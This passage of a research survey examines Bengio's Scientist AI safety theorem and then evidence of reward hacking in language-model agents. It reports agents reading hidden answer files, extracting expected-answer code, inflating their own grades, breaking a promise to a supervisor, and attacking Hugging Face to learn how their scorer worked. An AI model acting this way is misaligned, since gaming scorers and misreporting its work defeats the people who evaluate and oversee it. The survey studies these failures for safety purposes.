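The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose answers raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far they are from the posterior overall. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then

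chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

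Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so tiny because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor that wrongly rated flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in a thousand had that flaw, *R* would be at least one in a thousand.

They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training favours harmful consequences, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Neither quantity can be calculated in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors, and finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance of a dangerous predictor as extremely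 small "under clearly stated conditions". The conditions do most of the work:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, if a finite *C* exists |
| Confident errors become rare with more computation | Proved, if the predictor converges on the questions people ask |
| Networks can approximate posteriors over causal models | Tested on small problems |
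| The same methods work at the scale of leading AI systems | Assumed |
| *C* and *R* are small | Argued informally |
| The predictor understands factual statements as people do | Assumed, with tests proposed |
| The exact posterior, with its guardrail, is safe over a whole series of answers | Assumed |

The 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether current training methods meet its requirements. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

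### Errors where the stakes are highest

An approximate posterior could be accurate on most questions and still be wrong about a rare catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues propose widening safety margins, withholding answers when the predictor is uncertain, and reserving a share of the training for safety questions. The predictor can also spend longer on a hard question by generating possible explanations and averaging over them.

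These measures help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent seeking approval may search for the rare harmful plans that the guardrail approves, just as a planner's search finds its evaluator's errors. The result about confident errors concerns how often they occur across questions, and this search changes which questions the guardrail receives. The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover adversarial questions.

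Refusing to answer isn't always safe either. The 2026 analysis assumes that it is the cautious choice, which may be false in an emergency.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A program could ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the action, report the result, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this would create an agent, whether or not the user intended to. They propose having another copy of the predictor check each answer for danger, supported by laws against misuse. In the 2026 design, any goal-seeking happens in separate code that people can inspect, but the theorem does not cover the safety of agents built this way. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection and adds independent verification and operational controls.

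Such an agent would be a planner that uses the predictor to evaluate its plans. In the SmartVault, it could score each plan by how likely the diamond is to still be there, instead of by what the camera will show. An honest predictor would then give the photograph plan a low score, which is an important advantage over a planner that scores images.

But this works only if the predictor interprets "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about the diamond, not about what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain camera images, guards' reports and other records more briefly than separate explanations can. They accept that this only partly solves the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu described. *AI and World Models* (2026) similarly notes that any proof of safety depends on the world model.

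Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the logarithm of the odds of disaster. If 1,000 answers each added nearly that much, and the effects summed, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say designers would need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

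### Predicting people with bad intentions

A good predictor has to model liars and schemers, and their aims might influence its answers. Separating claims from facts is meant to prevent this. If a fraudster writes that an investment is safe, the predictor can attribute the claim to the fraudster's motive and still report that the investment is probably worthless.

It might also give too much weight to a theory in which a hidden schemer controls events, and so make predictions that serve the schemer. Or its network might contain a process with aims that never appear in the system's stated explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that either failure would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to cause serious harm, and they argue that such patterns are rare. This reply depends on *C* and *R* being small, so it gives no independent reason to think that they are.

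### When other people corrupt the data

Even if a Scientist AI has no reason to corrupt its data, people may have one. A company could flood the internet with claims that its product is safe. The system would record these only as claims, and if it knew they had a common source, it could count them as little more than one piece of evidence.

A false measurement is more dangerous, because the training set records direct measurements as facts. If somebody taped a photograph of a diamond over a camera and the recording system logged a diamond, the predictor would start from a false premise. Bengio and colleagues recommend checks on data quality, but they assume in their analysis that nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor.

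The system's answers could also distort its later training data without any intent to do so. LawZero's rules allow later training datasets to include records of what happened after an answer. If the predictor wrongly called a chemical safe and laboratories stopped testing it, the next dataset would contain less evidence of the mistake.

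## Language-model agents that go after the scorer when no reward is paid

Scientist AI is meant to be trained without ever being rewarded for the effects of its answers. Companies build today's language-model agents differently, first training a model to predict text and then using reinforcement learning. In coding, the reward may depend on whether the model's program passes a set of tests.

This training normally stops before release. When a customer asks the agent to fix a program, the agent receives no reward, and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay the same. It may still be able to influence a score, such as the result of the customer's own tests. The agent could raise that score by fixing the program or by altering the tests, and neither would change its weights. Past rewards help explain why the agent behaves as it does, but the present score can affect its behaviour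 only if the agent takes it into account.

The causal test for incentives is hard to apply to language-model agents. Unlike a planner's code, a language model's code doesn't specify a quantity for it to maximise, so researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with reward usually won't seek reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward.

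Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Those decisions were probably about trash, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens the robot's tendency to pick up trash. Training would strengthen a tendency to pursue the button only if that tendency already influenced the robot's choices.

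The robot may later discover what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again and less likely to deal with trash. A robot that cares about trash would therefore leave the button alone, just as a current-evaluator planner leaves its evaluator alone.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

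Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that if the theorems' conditions held for people, anyone could end up crossing the world to take cocaine, because the drug is so rewarding. Real agents never try most of the actions open to them, so training may never reinforce tampering.

Turner limits the argument to one family of learning algorithms and accepts that some agents could come to value reward. He also wrote that he hadn't yet analysed training that starts from a language model. That gap matters because a language model has been trained on text about rewards before it receives any. Turner has since accepted that such a model may already produce thoughts about reward, which training could then strengthen, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser. He cites an experiment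 in which Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

### What feedback cannot penalise

Abram Demski agrees that the definition of a reinforcement learner doesn't imply that it pursues reward. But he worries that no feedback can penalise a model for caring about the feedback process itself.

Suppose a grader marks 10,000 tasks, and on 100 of them it rejects the answer the designers intended and accepts a different one. A model that does what the designers intended gets 9,900 marks, while a model that aims to satisfy the grader can get all 10,000. The two models give the same answers on the other 9,900 tasks. The second model never has to score worse than the first on any task, and if the designers corrected the errors they noticed, it would adapt and do at least as well as before.

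Turner answered that designers can influence the result by choosing when to give rewards. If an agent comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, and caring about them already earns it high rewards, later training may barely change what it cares about. He also doubted that an agent holds competing theories about where its reward comes from, since reward only strengthens whatever led to the action.

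Demski tentatively disagreed. As he understood large networks, all the possible tendencies are present from the start, and the order of the training examples matters little. He thought this might be truer of language models than of other reinforcement learners. Turner offered the counterexample of an agent that cares about diamonds, finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could change it.

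That example shows that order can matter, but a language model in training doesn't normally control its learning rate. Turner's later concession also weakens his answer. If a language model learns about rewards from its first training data, designers can't easily instil values before it knows about them. Still, Demski's argument shows only that feedback can't rule out a model that cares about the grader, not that training will produce one.

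### When the model's own grade is the reward

Africa and Ting's experiment with self-grading used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
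|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The answer's accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The answer's accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The prompts in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions were identical, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade came from the link between grade and reward. On film reviews, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.20 under Selfgrade, but by little or nothing under Honest. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. On summaries, the gap was much larger, at 0.92 under Selfgrade and still 0.55 under Honest.

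Llama-3.1-8B mostly stopped doing its tasks under Selfgrade, but Mistral-7B still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Accuracy had no effect on the reward in this condition, so training did not push either model to stay accurate.

Cutting the link between grade and reward removed the inflation on the two tasks with clear answers but left more than half of it on summaries. The models gained nothing from this remaining inflation, and Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence. Some of it may also come from their measure of accuracy, which was word overlap with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so even a sensible grade could look inflated.

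Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades without any reward for it, for example to influence whether people deploy them. Their experiment leaves out a case that matters for deployed agents, in which a model learns to inflate its grades while doing so earns reward and continues after the reward stops.

### Inflated scores without any training

A score can become misleading even if nobody updates the model. In an early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same language model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge marked a college application essay out of ten and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human graders marked every version using the same guide, without seeing the earlier drafts.

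When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the human marks, which had fallen by the last round. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were also too high, but the human marks rose in the later rounds.

The conversation that the author and judge shared probably made the judge more generous. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without that conversation, gave marks close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human marks also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model, but that doesn't explain why the other copy was less generous. The author could have received the high marks without having any goal of fooling the judge.

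The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this inference-stage reward hacking because it happens while the model is in use. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares optimisation through weights, through prompts, and through selection among several outputs. Selection resembles a planner's search for errors in a learned evaluator. The paper shows that the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring error lies.

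### Agents that look for the answers

Recent agents also look for ways around a task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks and planted clues that pointed to a way of cheating. In one test, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue.

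Across ten kinds of task, average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied greatly by task, with GPT-6 Sol cheating in every creative-writing test but in none of the software engineering tests. Reading an answer file is evaluator error exploitation rather than tampering, because the scorer still works as designed and gives full marks to a copied answer.

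METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this behaviour can make a model's abilities hard to measure. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

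| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

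Such behaviour can also do damage outside a test. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### A literal reading of the task

Perhaps these agents are just following instructions. The prompt for the photograph test includes an instruction to aim for the highest score possible, which an agent might take to mean that any method is acceptable. METR also thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

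Some of what looks like cheating may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous request. Phan and colleagues found evidence for this in a chess test. The original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked them to demonstrate their chess ability with other players.

But clearer instructions didn't reliably prevent cheating. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to the prompts. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. In another test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment by its manager. After seven failed designs, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission and then immediately opened the file, so it had not misunderstood the task.

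### A habit left by training

Another explanation is that searching for answers often worked in training, and models continue to do it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the search as a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked their answers. Gui gave coding models problems in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems, looking through the project's history and sometimes the wider file system.

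This is consistent with a habit, but also with a model trying to score well. Only a search could show that there was nothing to find, and a model whose honest work is failing loses little by making a quick one.

A comparison of related models gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning contributes to exploiting loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into a single rate.

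If cheating is a habit, it should depend on how closely a situation resembles training. The differences between tasks in *CheatBench* are consistent with this. So is the result for Muse Spark 1.3, whose average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97% when Phan and colleagues replaced its maker's agent software with a general-purpose version. They didn't establish why the rate rose.

### A goal of satisfying the grader

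A model that aims to satisfy its grader should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that serves its developers behaves like one that serves its grader as long as the developers and the grader want the same thing, so the researchers made models believe that the two wanted different things.

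The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies tend to write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the grader has more influence on them than the leaders do. The documents didn't describe AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

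Using documents about only one party didn't work, because a model that learned what the grader wanted often inferred that everyone else wanted it too. It might then have followed the grader's preference to please its users. The researchers also checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

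They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. In a separate test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards task completion | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
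|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means would have produced similar rates in both columns. The model earned no reward during these tests, so it was responding to what it believed a grader would approve of.

A habit of cheating may also develop into this sort of goal, or at least accompany it. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned through training to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

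These results come from particular models and kinds of task, and the public didn't use the versions of o3 that were tested. The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

The results also don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. It still completes the task when it breaks its promise. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. But Højmark and colleagues selected that example by hand. Turner could be right that models don't pursue the reward signal itself, even if some pursue a grader's approval. An agent that pursues approval might game a customer's tests without pursuing control of the computer that once stored its rewards.

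Of the three explanations, a literal reading of the task accounts for the least cheating, since agents sometimes cheat after acknowledging that they shouldn't. The o3 experiment is the strongest evidence for a goal, but nobody has shown that the same goal causes the cheating in *CheatBench* or METR's tests. Habit remains a plausible explanation for much of that cheating, and the same model could have both the habit and the goal.

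The right remedy depends on the explanation. Clearer instructions help with misunderstandings, and training environments that don't leak answers would stop reinforcing the habit of looking for them. A goal of satisfying the grader is harder to remove, because penalising a model when it gets caught may only teach it what graders check. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was open enough to detect. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would be more concerned that they had learned to hide it.
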